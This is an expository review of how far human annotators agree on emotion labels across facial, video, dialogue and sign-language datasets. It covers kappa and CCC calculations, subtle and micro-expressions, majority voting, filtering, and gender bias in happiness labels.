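For continuous scores such as valence, researchers often report Pearson's correlation, *r*, which shows whether two annotators' scores rise and fall together. It misses constant differences. If one annotator scores every face exactly 0.3 higher than the other, *r* is still 1. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) includes the gap between the two means:

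CCC = 2*r*σ₁σ₂ / [σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]

If both annotators' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the constant gap of 0.3 lowers the CCC to 0.32/0.41 = 0.78.

### Agreement about faces

Most AffectNet images have only one annotator, but Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017), in *AffectNet*, had two annotators independently label each of 36,000 images. The two labels matched for 60.7% of the images. The team hired the annotators instead of using casual crowd workers, gave each three practice sessions and reviewed the results with them.

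The dataset's label counts allow a rough estimate of kappa. If both annotators used each of the eleven categories as often as it appears in the whole dataset, they would match on about 19% of images by chance, giving a kappa of (0.607 − 0.19)/(1 − 0.19), or about 0.5. Even this overstates agreement on emotions, because one of the eleven categories is "non-face", for drawings, watermarked pictures and failed crops. That category accounts for about a fifth of the whole dataset, and annotators agreed on it 84% of the time.

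Annotators agreed on happiness more than on any other emotion. When one annotator chose it, the other did too in 79.6% of cases. The figure was 50.8% for neutral and 9.6% for "none", a category for states such as boredom or shame that fit none of the listed emotions.

The same annotators agreed more on valence (correlation 0.82, CCC 0.82) than on arousal (0.57 and 0.55). Mollahosseini and colleagues suggest that a still image shows more clearly how positive an expression is than how excited the person is. On images where the two annotators chose the same category, the valence correlation rose to 0.95. This increase may partly reflect the labelling software, which showed a warning when a score fell outside the range set for the chosen emotion. For happiness, the range was above 0 for valence and −0.2 to 0.5 for arousal, so two annotators who chose happiness had a reason to give similar scores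 even if they judged the expression differently.

On a set of difficult AffectNet images, agreement with the original labels was only slightly above chance. In *Label quality in AffectNet*, Kim and Wallraven (2021) selected 100 confusing images from each of eight categories and asked 13 people to label them again. Of the 10,400 votes, 16.75% matched the original label. Votes unrelated to the original labels would have matched 12.5% of the time, because the eight categories were equally represented, so kappa is about 0.05.

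That result is weak evidence about AffectNet as a whole, because a trained annotator had picked the images for looking confusing, which probably favoured images whose original label seemed wrong. The 13 participants moved many votes to neutral and happiness. They still gave similar valence scores, with an average correlation of 0.87 between participants, compared with 0.47 for arousal. People may therefore agree on how pleasant an expression looks even when they label it differently.

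In FERPlus, an image's label can depend heavily on how many people annotate it. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016) treats the majority label from ten annotators as correct and compares it with the majority from fewer. The two matched 46% of the time with three annotators, about 67% with five, and above 80% with seven.

The 46% suggests that votes were widely spread. If five of the ten annotators had chosen the winning label for a face, a random three of the ten would contain a majority for it half the time. The rise towards 100% was inevitable because the smaller groups came from the same ten people. It shows that the label becomes more stable as votes accumulate, but not whether the final label is right.

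Kosti and colleagues measured agreement on EMOTIC's validation images, which have five annotators each. They calculated a kappa for each of 26 emotion categories, then averaged these values for each person shown. The average exceeded 0.30 for more than half of the images. Kappa usually pools all the images instead of scoring each one, so 0.30 isn't directly comparable with the estimate for AffectNet.

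On EMOTIC's scales from 1 to 10, annotators' scores for the same person had an average standard deviation of 1.04 for valence, 1.57 for arousal and 1.84 for dominance. As in AffectNet, annotators agreed more on valence than on arousal, although EMOTIC's annotators could see the body and surroundings.

### Newer figures from dialogue, text and sign language

Recent studies of other material also find modest agreement. Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, had four people relabel 200 utterances from each of four dialogue datasets. They counted the original label as a fifth annotator and averaged Cohen's kappa over all pairs. Only 35% of cases showed strong agreement, and neutral utterances dominated those.

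*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) studied three annotators who labelled 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. In *EmoSign* (Chua, Fang and colleagues, 2025), three Deaf signers labelled emotions in 200 clips of American Sign Language. *Training Speech Emotion Classifier Without Categorical Annotations* (Shamsi and Tahon, 2022) compared two older speech corpora, the acted dialogues of IEMOCAP and the spontaneous speech of MSP-Podcast.

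| Dataset | Material | Year of report | Measure | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MELD | Television dialogue, with multimodal information | 2026 | Cohen's κ | 0.43 |
| EmoryNLP | Dialogue from the same television series | 2026 | Cohen's κ | 0.14 |
| DailyDialog | Everyday dialogue | 2026 | Cohen's κ | 0.29 |
| IEMOCAP, relabelled | Acted dialogue | 2026 | Cohen's κ | 0.27 |
| IEMOCAP, original labels | Acted speech | 2022 | Fleiss' κ | 0.48 |
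| MSP-Podcast | Spontaneous speech | 2022 | Fleiss' κ | 0.23 |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | Text | 2026 | Krippendorff's α | 0.09 to 0.28 by emotion |
| EmoSign | Sign language video | 2025 | Krippendorff's α | 0.12 to 0.70 by emotion |

None of these figures comes from still photographs of faces, and the rows could differ for several reasons. IEMOCAP appears twice, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.48, because different people labelled it under different conditions.

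The Hemingway figures are especially hard to interpret because one annotator gave an emotion to only 184 of the 1,677 sentences. If every blank counts as "no emotion", that person barely agrees with the other two. On the 184 sentences alone, their agreement is much closer to the level between the other two. Ohman and Koufakou conclude that the missing answers reflected limited effort, and they consider the usual agreement coefficients poorly suited to tasks that allow several emotions per item.

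Chua and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.593 for EmoSign, but the simple mean of their ten emotion values is 0.39. Agreement was 0.70 for joy and only 0.12 for negative surprise. The clips were also unusually expressive, because the team chose those whose captions had the most positive or negative wording. Annotators might agree less on ordinary signing.

### Emotions and activities on the same material

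A fair comparison of agreement on emotions and activities would have the same annotators label both in the same recordings, with the same number of options and the same agreement measure. The two large datasets that come closest to this are AVA, which labels actions in films, and BoLD (the Body Language Dataset), which labels emotions in films from AVA's list.

In *ARBEE*, Luo, Ye and colleagues (2018) built BoLD by cutting 150 of the films into new clips and removing facial close-ups. They aimed for five annotators per character, who could replay the clip, hear the sound and tick any of EMOTIC's 26 emotions. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.154 across the emotions. It was highest for happiness (0.385), followed by anger (0.287) and pain (0.273), and lowest for yearning (0.030).

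The same annotators also recorded each character's gender, with a kappa of 0.863. This shows that they were paying attention and usually looking at the right person, though it doesn't test the claim directly because gender is not an activity. Kappa was only 0.462 for age, where they chose between child, teenager and adult. Most of the characters were adults, and this imbalance probably lowered kappa, as in the example with 90% happy faces. Rarity may also have lowered the scores for the less common emotions.

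AVA has a different safeguard. In *AVA*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2017) asked several annotators to propose actions from a list of 80. Three annotators then checked the proposals, and the team kept the actions that at least two confirmed. *The AVA-Kinetics Localized Human Actions Video Dataset* (2020) describes the same rule for a later extension.

This two-out-of-three rule filters proposed labels and can't be converted into a kappa. If three people tossed coins to confirm or reject each proposal, half of the proposals would still pass. Confirming a suggested label is also easier than finding one without help. AVA's rule therefore can't show how much more people agree on its actions than on BoLD's emotions, even though the two datasets share some films.

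Gu and colleagues also report difficulties with actions. Annotators inevitably missed some correct actions when they had to find them all in a list of 80, so the team separated proposing labels from checking them. Earlier work on video had found substantial disagreement about when an action starts and ends. AVA avoids much of this problem by having annotators judge whether an action is happening at a given moment, shown with a second and a half of video on either side.

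The clearest counter-evidence is COCO-a, a dataset of actions in photographs, which shows that annotators can disagree about activities too. Ronchi and Perona (2015), in *Describing Common Human Visual Actions in Images*, asked three annotators to select every applicable action from a list of 140. On average, each image had 19.2 actions selected by at least one annotator, 11.1 by at least two, and 6.1 by all three, so the three agreed on only 32% of the actions that any of them chose.

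But unanimity among three people is a strict standard, especially with such a long list. The figures imply that 8.1 actions per image had one vote, 5.0 had two and 6.1 had three. That makes 36.4 votes, or about 12.1 per annotator. Any two annotators shared (5.0 + 3 × 6.1)/3 = 7.8 actions on average, so when one annotator chose an action, a second annotator also chose it about 64% of the time. With 140 options for each interaction, very little of this overlap would be due to chance, and a kappa pooled over all the actions would be roughly 0.6. It would probably be lower if calculated separately for each action, because annotators can easily agree by chance on a few very common actions, such as being with someone.

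On the same overlap measure, the two annotators who completed the task for the Hemingway sentences reached about 40%, with only eight emotions to choose from. A novel is very different from a photograph, so the gap between 64% and 40% can't be attributed to emotions alone, but it is consistent with BoLD's low kappas.

The action list also had an advantage because Ronchi and Perona kept actions that they expected a child of six to eight to distinguish easily by sight. They included "lie down" but not "relax". If the list had included relaxing, waiting or comforting someone, agreement might have been lower. The important difference may be whether a label describes something visible or requires an inference about someone's mind. Emotion labels usually require such an inference, and activity datasets tend to leave out labels that do.

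COCO-a could support a more direct comparison, because its annotators also chose among six emotions for the people in the same photographs. Driver-monitoring datasets could be used too. *AIDE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) labels both the driver's emotion and the driver's behaviour, and *MMTL-UniAD* (2025) reports that the dataset has 2,898 samples. The comparison requires separate answers from at least two annotators for each task, not just the final labels.

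### What makes emotion labels diverge

The most basic cause is that annotators cannot check an emotion label against a visible event. Two annotators who disagree about whether a man drank from a glass can replay the video and look for the glass at his lips, but if they disagree about whether he was sad, replaying it may only confirm each person's impression.

Even when the situation has a clear outcome, the face may not reveal it. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment with photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. Viewers couldn't tell winners from losers by the face alone, but they could when they saw the body. The experimenters could check these answers against the score, but most photographs from the web come without a correct answer.

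When context is missing, annotators have to guess it. One person may imagine a party around a cropped face, and another an argument. *EmotiCon* (Mittal, Guhan and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which viewers of silent videos could infer emotion from the surroundings even when the face and body were masked.

Context doesn't always make annotators agree, though. BoLD's annotators watched video with sound and visible bodies, yet their average kappa was only 0.154. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on text in which context generally brought labels closer to what the writers or speakers reported feeling. But context could also make labels less consistent, because the order in which annotators saw the samples influenced their judgements.

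Emotions also vary in intensity, so annotators must decide how strong an expression has to be to count as an emotion, which is much harder when the expression is weak. Two annotators may see the same slight smile and give it similar valence scores, such as 0.1 and 0.2, yet label it "neutral" and "happiness" only because they use different cut-offs. Walking has borderline cases too, but it is usually clear whether a person is walking.

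Overlapping emotion categories cause disagreement whether an expression is subtle or intense. In AffectNet, when one annotator chose fear, the other chose surprise 15% of the time, and when one chose disgust, the other chose anger 13% of the time. The emotions in each pair share some facial movements, such as widened eyes for fear and surprise. EMOTIC reduced about 400 emotion words to 26 categories considered visually distinguishable. Even so, 46% of people labelled with annoyance were also labelled with anger.

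The choice of categories may explain part of the gap in agreement between MELD and EmoryNLP, which both use dialogue from *Friends*. EmoryNLP includes labels such as "peaceful" and "powerful", which Ben Khalifa and colleagues describe as subtle and dependent on context. EmoryNLP's kappa was 0.14, compared with 0.43 for MELD. But MELD's annotators also had multimodal information, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

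Annotators who must choose a single emotion can disagree even when they see the same thing in a face. If two annotators both see equal amounts of happiness and surprise, and each chooses between them by tossing a coin, they will disagree half the time. FERPlus required annotators to choose one emotion. In a pilot for BoLD that offered only basic emotions, participants often said that none of the options suited the clip.

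In the Hemingway study, the two annotators who completed the task gave the same primary emotion in 42% of cases. Agreement rose to 62% when any shared primary, secondary or tertiary label counted as a match. Part of this increase is due to chance, because the looser standard is easier to meet. Letting annotators choose how many labels to give also creates disagreement, since some people tick many boxes and others tick one.

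Finally, some annotators are careless. Niu and colleagues cite a comparison of four crowdsourcing platforms in which about half of the participants failed at least one attention check. Other annotators are careful but read expressions differently, so a low score could come from either group.

Luo and colleagues tried to reduce carelessness with an empathy test, control clips and a statistical estimate of each annotator's reliability. Removing unreliable annotators' answers raised BoLD's average kappa only from 0.154 to 0.173. They also collected more than 300 annotations for each of nine control clips and found that the annotators' own age and gender had little effect. Nine clips are a small sample, and Niu and colleagues cite research that did find such effects.

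These causes usually occur together, so nobody can say precisely how much each contributes, but BoLD helps narrow them down. Its annotators had context, could choose more than one emotion and passed several quality checks, yet they still agreed far less about emotions than about gender. Rare categories and the absence of facial close-ups may explain part of the result. Much of the rest is probably because nothing visible would settle a dispute about emotion.

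### Why agreement does not make a label true

Annotators can consistently agree on the wrong emotion label. For example, ten annotators might all label a man's scowl as anger when he is concentrating. Ohman and Koufakou make the same point about labeling text.

Agreement among annotators is evidence for a label of perceived emotion, because that label describes what viewers see in the face. A label of felt emotion needs evidence from a source other than the annotators, no matter how high their kappa is.

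A project can also raise agreement without making its labels more accurate, by recruiting annotators with similar backgrounds, training them to follow one convention or removing those who dissent. Niu and colleagues warn that a less diverse group may agree more without giving more meaningful labels. Merging categories has the same effect. If AffectNet had combined fear and surprise, every disagreement between the two would have become a match.

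EmoSign's annotators reached an alpha of 0.74 for overall sentiment, from negative to positive, but only 0.37 for anger and 0.33 for sadness. They agreed more on the broader question, but sentiment ratings don't distinguish anger from sadness, which a user of the dataset may need to do.

New readers don't always prefer a dataset's accepted labels, either. Niu and colleagues took texts to which the language model GPT-4 and the original human annotators had given different emotion labels, and showed both labels to 59 people without revealing the source of each. These evaluators generally preferred GPT-4's labels, though their preference doesn't prove what the writers felt.

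Low agreement doesn't make labels useless. Averaging can produce stable scores from inconsistent individuals. If the scores of two annotators have a correlation of *r*, the averages of two separate groups of *k* annotators have an expected correlation of

*k**r* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which assumes that annotators are interchangeable and make independent errors. AffectNet's correlation for arousal between single annotators was 0.567. Between averages of ten annotators, it would rise to 5.67/6.10 = 0.93. AffectNet's labels don't get this benefit because each comes from a single annotator. Averaging removes only the errors that vary from person to person. If most people make the same mistake about a face, adding annotators makes the mistaken label look more reliable.

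AffectNet's test set needed one label per image, but the two annotators disagreed on 39.3% of the images. In 29.5% of these cases, one annotator had chosen the label that matched the original search term, so Mollahosseini and colleagues used that label. For the rest, they picked one of the two labels at random, which decided about 28% of all test labels. On those images, a classifier can be marked wrong even when it agrees with one of the trained annotators.

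## What makes subtle expressions hard to label

Subtle expressions are especially hard to label. Researchers call an expression subtle when it is weak, lacks some of its usual movements, lasts only a fraction of a second, or mixes several emotions. Each of these needs a different kind of label.

| Kind | Example | Label that can record it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low intensity | Brows that drop slightly in annoyance | AU intensity grades, or valence and arousal scores |
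| Partial movement | A smile that raises the lip corners but not the cheeks | AU codes (AU12 without AU6) |
| Short duration (micro-expression) | A nose wrinkle that disappears within half a second | Start, peak and end times marked on a video |
| Blend | A face that looks both happy and surprised | Several categories at once, or a soft label |

A single emotion category can't record that an expression is blended, faint or limited to part of the face, or that the photograph is blurred. A soft label, which records how annotators' votes were split, works for blends but doesn't explain the split. Six votes for neutral and four for happiness could come from a faint smile, a mouth-only smile or a blurred photograph.

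### Weaker expressions, fewer correct answers

Researchers can vary intensity by morphing a photograph of a neutral face into an emotional one and stopping at different points. This gives exact steps, but all the features change together, which they may not do on a real face. *Validation of the Amsterdam Dynamic Facial Expression Set* (Wingenbach, Ashwin and Brosnan, 2016) used real recordings instead. Twelve people had posed nine emotions and a neutral face, and the team ended each emotional recording at a low, intermediate or high point. Every clip lasted about a second and began with the face at rest.

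Ninety-two viewers chose from ten answers, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time. They picked the intended emotion for 56% of the low-intensity clips, 68% of the intermediate ones and 75% of the high ones. The weaker expressions had also been visible for less time, which could have lowered viewers' accuracy, so a second experiment with 30 people showed only the first and last frames, each for a fixed time. Accuracy again rose with intensity.

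Utanğaç and Lander (2026), in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, tested 227 people online with low- and high-intensity clips of eight performers from the same Amsterdam set. Averaged over the nine emotions, their figures are 52% for the low-intensity clips and 73% for the high-intensity clips.

| Emotion | Wingenbach and colleagues: low / intermediate / high (%) | Utanğaç and Lander: low / high (%) |
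| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise | 90 / 92 / 95 | 85.8 / 95.0 |
| Happiness | 68 / 90 / 96 | 70.8 / 94.8 |
| Sadness | 72 / 82 / 84 | 55.0 / 75.5 |
| Anger | 60 / 79 / 85 | 46.7 / 81.9 |
| Disgust | 58 / 66 / 71 | 59.6 / 72.3 |
| Fear | 51 / 63 / 71 | 49.8 / 62.5 |
| Embarrassment | 46 / 63 / 85 | 44.3 / 86.1 |
| Contempt | 27 / 37 / 41 | 32.8 / 50.5 |
| Pride | 30 / 45 / 52 | 24.9 / 41.6 |

Surprise is still easy to recognise when it is weak, but recognition of embarrassment drops by about 40 points in both experiments. Viewers often missed contempt and pride even at full strength, so low intensity can't be the main reason those two are hard to recognise.

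These experiments measure how often viewers identify the emotion the performer posed, not how often they agree with each other, but we can use accuracy to calculate a minimum for agreement. If each viewer is right 56% of the time, two independent viewers will both be right on at least 31% of clips. At 75% accuracy, the minimum is 56%. Agreement would be higher if viewers also made the same mistakes.

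The low-intensity clips were not very faint. Thirty other people rated their intensity at 42 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for the high-intensity clips and 9 for neutral faces. Recognition would probably be worse for the fainter expressions in ordinary conversation.

Weak facial movements still carry information about expression. In *Towards smart glasses for facial expression recognition using OMG and machine learning*, software classified expressions using sensors in a pair of glasses. It was 95% accurate for high-intensity expressions and 92% accurate for low-intensity ones, which it more often classified as neutral. A camera across the room may not pick up the same movements.

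### Posed and spontaneous expressions

Posed expressions tend to be stronger than spontaneous ones, so comparing the two is another way to study subtlety. Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, compared nine databases of posed expressions with five of spontaneous reactions to videos or tasks. They tested 124 observers and FACET, a commercial program, on a sample of 162 clips. Both were right about 65% of the time, and both did better on posed clips.

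The observers rated posed expressions as more intense (4.5 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale) and less natural (3.7 against 4.9). People recognised an expression more often when it looked more intense and less often when it looked more natural.

The team then ran FACET on all 3,812 suitable clips. It matched the database's label for 70% of the posed clips and 45% of the spontaneous ones, ranging from 26% to 97% across databases. Posed faces came closer to the textbook combinations of action units, and this closeness explained about 26% of the variation in FACET's success. For happiness, raised lip corners contributed about three times as much as raised cheeks, so software like this could easily label a mouth-only smile as happiness.

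An intense expression can still be hard for software to label. Observers rated the clips from GEMEP, a posed database, among the most intense and the most natural, yet FACET labeled only 34% of them correctly. The spontaneous recordings tended to have smaller faces and more head movement, which may account for part of their lower scores.

A bigger difficulty is that a spontaneous clip's label usually reflects the emotion a task was meant to produce, and the person may have felt or shown something else. In three of the spontaneous databases, FACET labelled between 50% and 91% of surprise and fear clips as happiness. Krumhuber and colleagues suggest that the people in these clips were smiling. If someone laughed after being startled, the software's label of "happiness" would count as an error even though it fairly describes the face.

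People can also struggle to label subtle expressions. In *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, ten psychology students sorted videos of participants' faces into five categories. They correctly identified 44% of the neutral clips, 44% of the disgust clips and 33% of the amusement clips. They identified only 19% of the fear clips, which was no better than guessing. A machine classifier did better than chance, so the faces contained some information that the students didn't use.

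### Reliable codes for movements

A trained coder can record only facial movements, without labeling the emotion, but this is slow. *An Overview of Facial Micro-Expression Analysis* (2020) puts the training at about 100 hours and the coding at about two hours per minute of video.

Certified coders usually agree with each other. For *FERA 2017* (2017), a competition for software that detects action units (AUs), two certified coders independently coded about 11% of the original data. Their judgements of whether each AU was present had a Matthews correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In an expanded dataset, the average was 0.79, ranging from 0.69 to 0.91. Agreement on intensity, measured with a different type of correlation, was 0.85. These figures combine strong and weak movements, so they probably overstate agreement on the weakest.

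Weak facial movements are particularly hard to code automatically. *From recognition to expression* compared a certified coder with the program OpenFace on people with normal and raised blood pressure. The two agreed less on the groups with raised blood pressure, who showed fewer strong negative expressions. OpenFace also gave lower intensity scores than the coder throughout. Part of the drop in agreement may be statistical, because kappa, a measure of agreement, falls when a movement is rare.

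Annotators have to find a micro-expression before they can label it. *DFME* (2023) had five annotators mark the frames where each expression started, peaked and ended, and used the median of their answers. An expression counted as a micro-expression if it lasted less than 500 milliseconds in total or reached its peak in less than 250 milliseconds. Two certified coders then recorded the AUs.

The usual measure of reliability for micro-expressions is

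*R* = 2 × (AUs that both coders marked) / (total AUs marked by the two coders).

If one coder marks AU4 and AU7 and the other marks only AU4, *R* is 2 × 1/3 = 0.67. The two coders of *DFME* reached 0.83, and those of *MMME* (2025), a newer dataset, reached 0.84. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) lists figures from 0.71 to 0.846 for five other datasets. Unlike kappa, *R* has no correction for chance. In DFME, it also covers only clips already identified as micro-expressions, so it doesn't measure disagreement about whether a clip contained one.

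### Why a reliable code doesn't settle the emotion

CASME II, a Chinese micro-expression dataset, has the highest reliability of those five, at 0.846. Yet *Objective Classes for Micro-Facial Expression Recognition* (2017) found many conflicts between its AU codes and its emotion labels. For example, clips of two different people both had the code AU4 (lowered brows), but one was labeled "disgust" and the other "others".

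Two different labels for the same facial movement can both be correct. *A Dynamic 3D Spontaneous Micro-expression Database* (2021) describes a similar dataset whose emotion labels are based on the action units (AUs), the content of the video being watched, and the person's own report. Software trained only on the faces is given one movement with two labels and can't use the AU code to choose between them.

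Micro-expressions are especially hard to label because they contain so little movement. In the datasets that *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* lists, the average clip has between 1.25 and 1.70 action units (AUs), and many emotions share a single movement such as a lowered brow. There is also no standard guide for converting AUs into emotions. According to *An Overview of Facial Micro-Expression Analysis*, datasets use different rules, so the same AUs could be labeled as different emotions in different datasets.

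### When "neutral" means "not sure"

An annotator may use the same label, "neutral", when a face shows no expression, when the expression is too weak to name, or when none of the other options fit.

In early trials for *DAiSEE*, a dataset of students watching videos, Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) found that annotators often chose "neutral" when they were unsure. The team removed that option and made annotators pick a level for each state. This avoids a vague label, but it also forces annotators who can't tell to guess, and their guesses look as confident as any other label.

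*Enhancing Ambiguous Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition with Soft Label-based Data Augmentation* (Kawamura, Hayashi et al., 2025) found that in DFEW, a collection of film clips with ten votes each, clips of every other emotion often received votes for neutral too. The paper's model frequently misclassified other emotions as neutral, especially disgust.

The model in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* similarly classified 23% of sad faces and 54% of contemptuous ones in FERPlus as neutral. The figure for contempt is unreliable because the test set probably had only 24 contemptuous faces, as all the percentages for contempt are multiples of 1/24. Commercial software can have the same tendency, which *Multimodal Biometric Framework for Evaluating Emotional Impact of Chromatic Manipulation* calls a "neutral bias" in its discussion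 of AFFDEX.

But people don't always fall back on neutral. Wingenbach and colleagues report a corrected hit rate, which multiplies the ordinary hit rate for an answer by the share of times that answer was right. For neutral, the ordinary rate was 89% and the corrected rate 82%, so about 92% of "neutral" answers were right. Each viewer saw 36 neutral clips and 324 emotional ones. As a rough estimate from these averages, each viewer labeled only about three emotional clips as neutral.

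The difference may be that these viewers had just seen each face at rest, so they could tell that something had moved. Someone labeling a photograph can't make that comparison and may mistake a permanent crease on an older face for a weak expression.

### What majority voting hides

Suppose ten annotators label a face, and four choose neutral, three sad and three angry. The majority rule used with FERPlus labels the face neutral, just as it would if all ten had chosen neutral.

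However, six of the ten annotators saw a negative emotion. Neutral got the most votes because those six split theirs between two labels. If the annotators had first been asked whether the face showed any emotion, six would have said yes and four no. Valence scores would also have kept some of this information. If the four who chose neutral gave 0 and the other six gave −0.5, the average would be −0.3, which is mildly unpleasant.

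Other datasets would treat the same votes differently. FERV39k-Plus, which Kawamura and colleagues built by relabelling an older video dataset, would label the face neutral but keep the vote shares. *MAFW* (2022) accepts an emotion only if at least half of the annotators chose it with enough confidence, so this face would have no valid label. DFEW would keep the votes but leave the face out of its single-label set.

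For the original *FERV39k* (2022), annotators chose from 26 detailed labels, which the platform converted into seven categories before the vote. This hid any disagreement between two kinds of anger. Professional researchers also voted on doubtful clips, and their votes counted double.

MAFW has a separate set for blended emotions, with 4,058 clips in 32 combinations. The set excludes combinations with ten or fewer examples, so rare blends are missing. Each of the 9,172 clips with a valid label also gets a single emotion for the main benchmark. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026) reports that 4,295 of these clips, or 47%, have at least two valid emotions.

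### What filtering removes

Many datasets drop the items on which annotators disagree. In DFEW, this filter removed 26% of the clips, leaving 12,059 of 16,372 in the single-label set. *DFEW* (2020), the dataset's own paper, requires more than six votes for one emotion, and *OpenAHBU* (2026) says seven. But the vote counts from Kawamura and colleagues show that about 20% of the retained clips had exactly six, so the actual threshold must be six.

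The removed clips probably include many weak expressions and blends, along with dark shots, hidden faces and careless votes. A vote count can't distinguish these cases. The filter probably also changes the mix of emotions. Annotators rarely split their votes between happiness and another emotion, so happy clips pass more easily than those showing fear or disgust.

Annotators often disagreed even on the retained clips. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* reports at least one dissenting vote on 8,583 of the 11,697 clips in the standard test folds, or 73%.

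Filtering the test set makes accuracy look better than it would be in use, where a model also encounters the kinds of faces that were filtered out. The best model that Kawamura and colleagues tested was right on about 75% of the retained DFEW clips. If it matched the most common answer on 40% of the removed clips (an invented figure), its accuracy on the whole collection would be about 66%.

Filtering the training set may also do harm. Kawamura's team trained one model only on clips with nearly unanimous labels and another on an equal number of clips from the single-label set, with any level of agreement. Average accuracy across the seven emotions was 56.1% for the first and 58.7% for the second. The gap is small, and ambiguity may not be its only cause. The team repeated some clips to balance the emotions, and the near-unanimous set probably needed more repeats because it had fewer examples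 of the rare emotions.

### Engagement, boredom and mild discomfort

Some states are subtle most of the time. A student may hardly move whether they are following a lecture or have stopped listening. DAiSEE, a widely used dataset of such states, consists of ten-second webcam clips of 112 students aged 18 to 30. The clips are labeled for engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration at four levels, from very low to very high.

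Ten crowd workers labelled each clip. Gupta and colleagues compared every worker with a panel of psychologists and discarded the votes of those whose weighted kappa was below 0.5. The median clip kept only four of its ten votes. The team dropped clips with fewer than four, which reduced the dataset from 12,583 clips to 9,068.

The final labels matched the psychologists' labels for 70% of the videos that the psychologists also labelled. This isn't an independent check, because the team used the same psychologists to choose which workers to keep. In an easier test, ten people only had to accept or reject the labels of 100 clips, and the majority accepted 84. For ten of the 16 rejected labels, they disputed only the level, such as whether engagement was low or very low.

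The levels are also very uneven:

| State | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | 61 | 459 | 4,477 | 4,071 |
| Boredom | 3,869 | 2,931 | 1,934 | 334 |
| Confusion | 6,024 | 2,191 | 752 | 101 |
| Frustration | 6,986 | 1,649 | 346 | 87 |

Engagement is high or very high in 94.3% of the clips. When Gupta and colleagues reduced the four levels to "engaged" and "not engaged", their best model was 94.6% accurate, barely better than always answering "engaged". With all four levels, the best accuracy was 57.9%. The hard part is telling high from very high engagement, and a face may not show that difference.

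Vedantham, Chouti and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Bias*, tested DAiSEE's labels by running two valence and arousal models on 100 images labeled as engaged and 100 labeled as bored. They expected the engaged faces to have positive valence, but the average was −0.02 with one model and −0.42 with the other. They concluded that the engagement labels contain substantial noise and that the boredom labels are more reliable.

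That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The two models differ by 0.4 on the same images, so at least one is a poor reference. An engaged student may look neutral, in which case the expectation was wrong and the labels could be right. The average valence for boredom was also close to zero (0.08 and 0.01), although boredom is supposed to be unpleasant. The audit does show that neither engagement nor boredom has a distinctive average valence on the face.

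*Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025) also turns the clips into an image dataset, which adds another problem because the workers judged ten seconds of video. If every frame takes its clip's label, a student who glances away for a second will look bored in frames labeled "engaged". In the original tests, models that used the sequence of frames generally did better than models that judged each frame separately.

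Mild discomfort is similarly hard to label, and DAiSEE has no label for it. A student with a sore back and a student working on a hard problem may both lower their brows slightly, and a FACS coder would record AU4 for both.

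## Gender and age bias inside the labels

Annotation bias is a systematic difference in the labels people give to different groups for the same facial movement. Adding annotators averages out random disagreement but not this bias, because the biased errors mostly go in one direction.

Majority voting can enlarge a gender bias that annotators share. Suppose a man and a woman show the same slight smile, and each annotator has a 45% chance of calling the man happy and a 55% chance of calling the woman happy. With one annotator per face, the gap is 10 points. With a majority vote of 11 independent annotators, the man is labeled "happy" 37% of the time and the woman 63%. With 41 annotators, about as many as RAF-DB used, the figures are roughly 26% and 74%. For clear smiles, voting shrinks the gap. If the chances were 80% and 90%, nearly every majority vote would be "happy" for both.

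### Comparing faces with the same action units

Women are over-represented among the happy faces in internet datasets, which is a stereotypical skew. Perhaps the women in them really smile more, or perhaps annotators are quicker to call a woman's smile happy. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, tried to separate the two explanations. By their definition, labels are unbiased if they are independent of gender once the action units are fixed. For happiness, this means

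P(happy | AU6, AU12, man) = P(happy | AU6, AU12, woman).

Chen and Joo detected AU12 (raised lip corners) and AU6 (raised cheeks) with OpenFace and used a classifier to assign gender where a dataset had no gender labels. They then compared how often men and women with the same detected movements had the label "happy":

| Dataset | Neither movement: men / women (%) | Lip corners only: men / women (%) | Both: men / women (%) |
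| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AffectNet, manual labels | 8.6 / 12.5 | 60.8 / 72.5 | 77.8 / 86.0 |
| ExpW | 17.6 / 21.5 | 66.3 / 77.0 | 80.1 / 87.0 |
| RAF-DB | 19.7 / 19.2 | 82.2 / 86.8 | 80.8 / 90.5 |
| Chicago Face Database | Too few for a test | 38.3 / 48.7 | 88.4 / 89.0 |
| KDEF | Too few for a test | Too few for a test | 83.8 / 77.1 |

In the three internet datasets, every gap for a detected smile favours women and is statistically significant. Neither laboratory dataset has a significant gap.

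The AffectNet rates also allow a rough estimate of how much of the overall gap comes from the labels. They imply that about 38% of the women and 26% of the men were labelled "happy", and that OpenFace detected raised lip corners on 39% of the women and 27% of the men. If the men had shown the same mix of movements as the women but kept their own labelling rates, about 32% of them would have been labelled "happy". Differences in detected smiling therefore explain about half of the gap, leaving five or six points. Those points measure annotation bias only if the two action units capture everything relevant about the face.

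### Is the gap wider for a partial smile?

A stereotype might have more influence when the face gives less information. In AffectNet, the gap is 11.7 points for raised lip corners alone and 8.2 for the full smile. ExpW is similar, with 10.7 and 6.9. But in RAF-DB, the gap is smaller for raised lip corners alone (4.7 points) than for the full smile (9.7).
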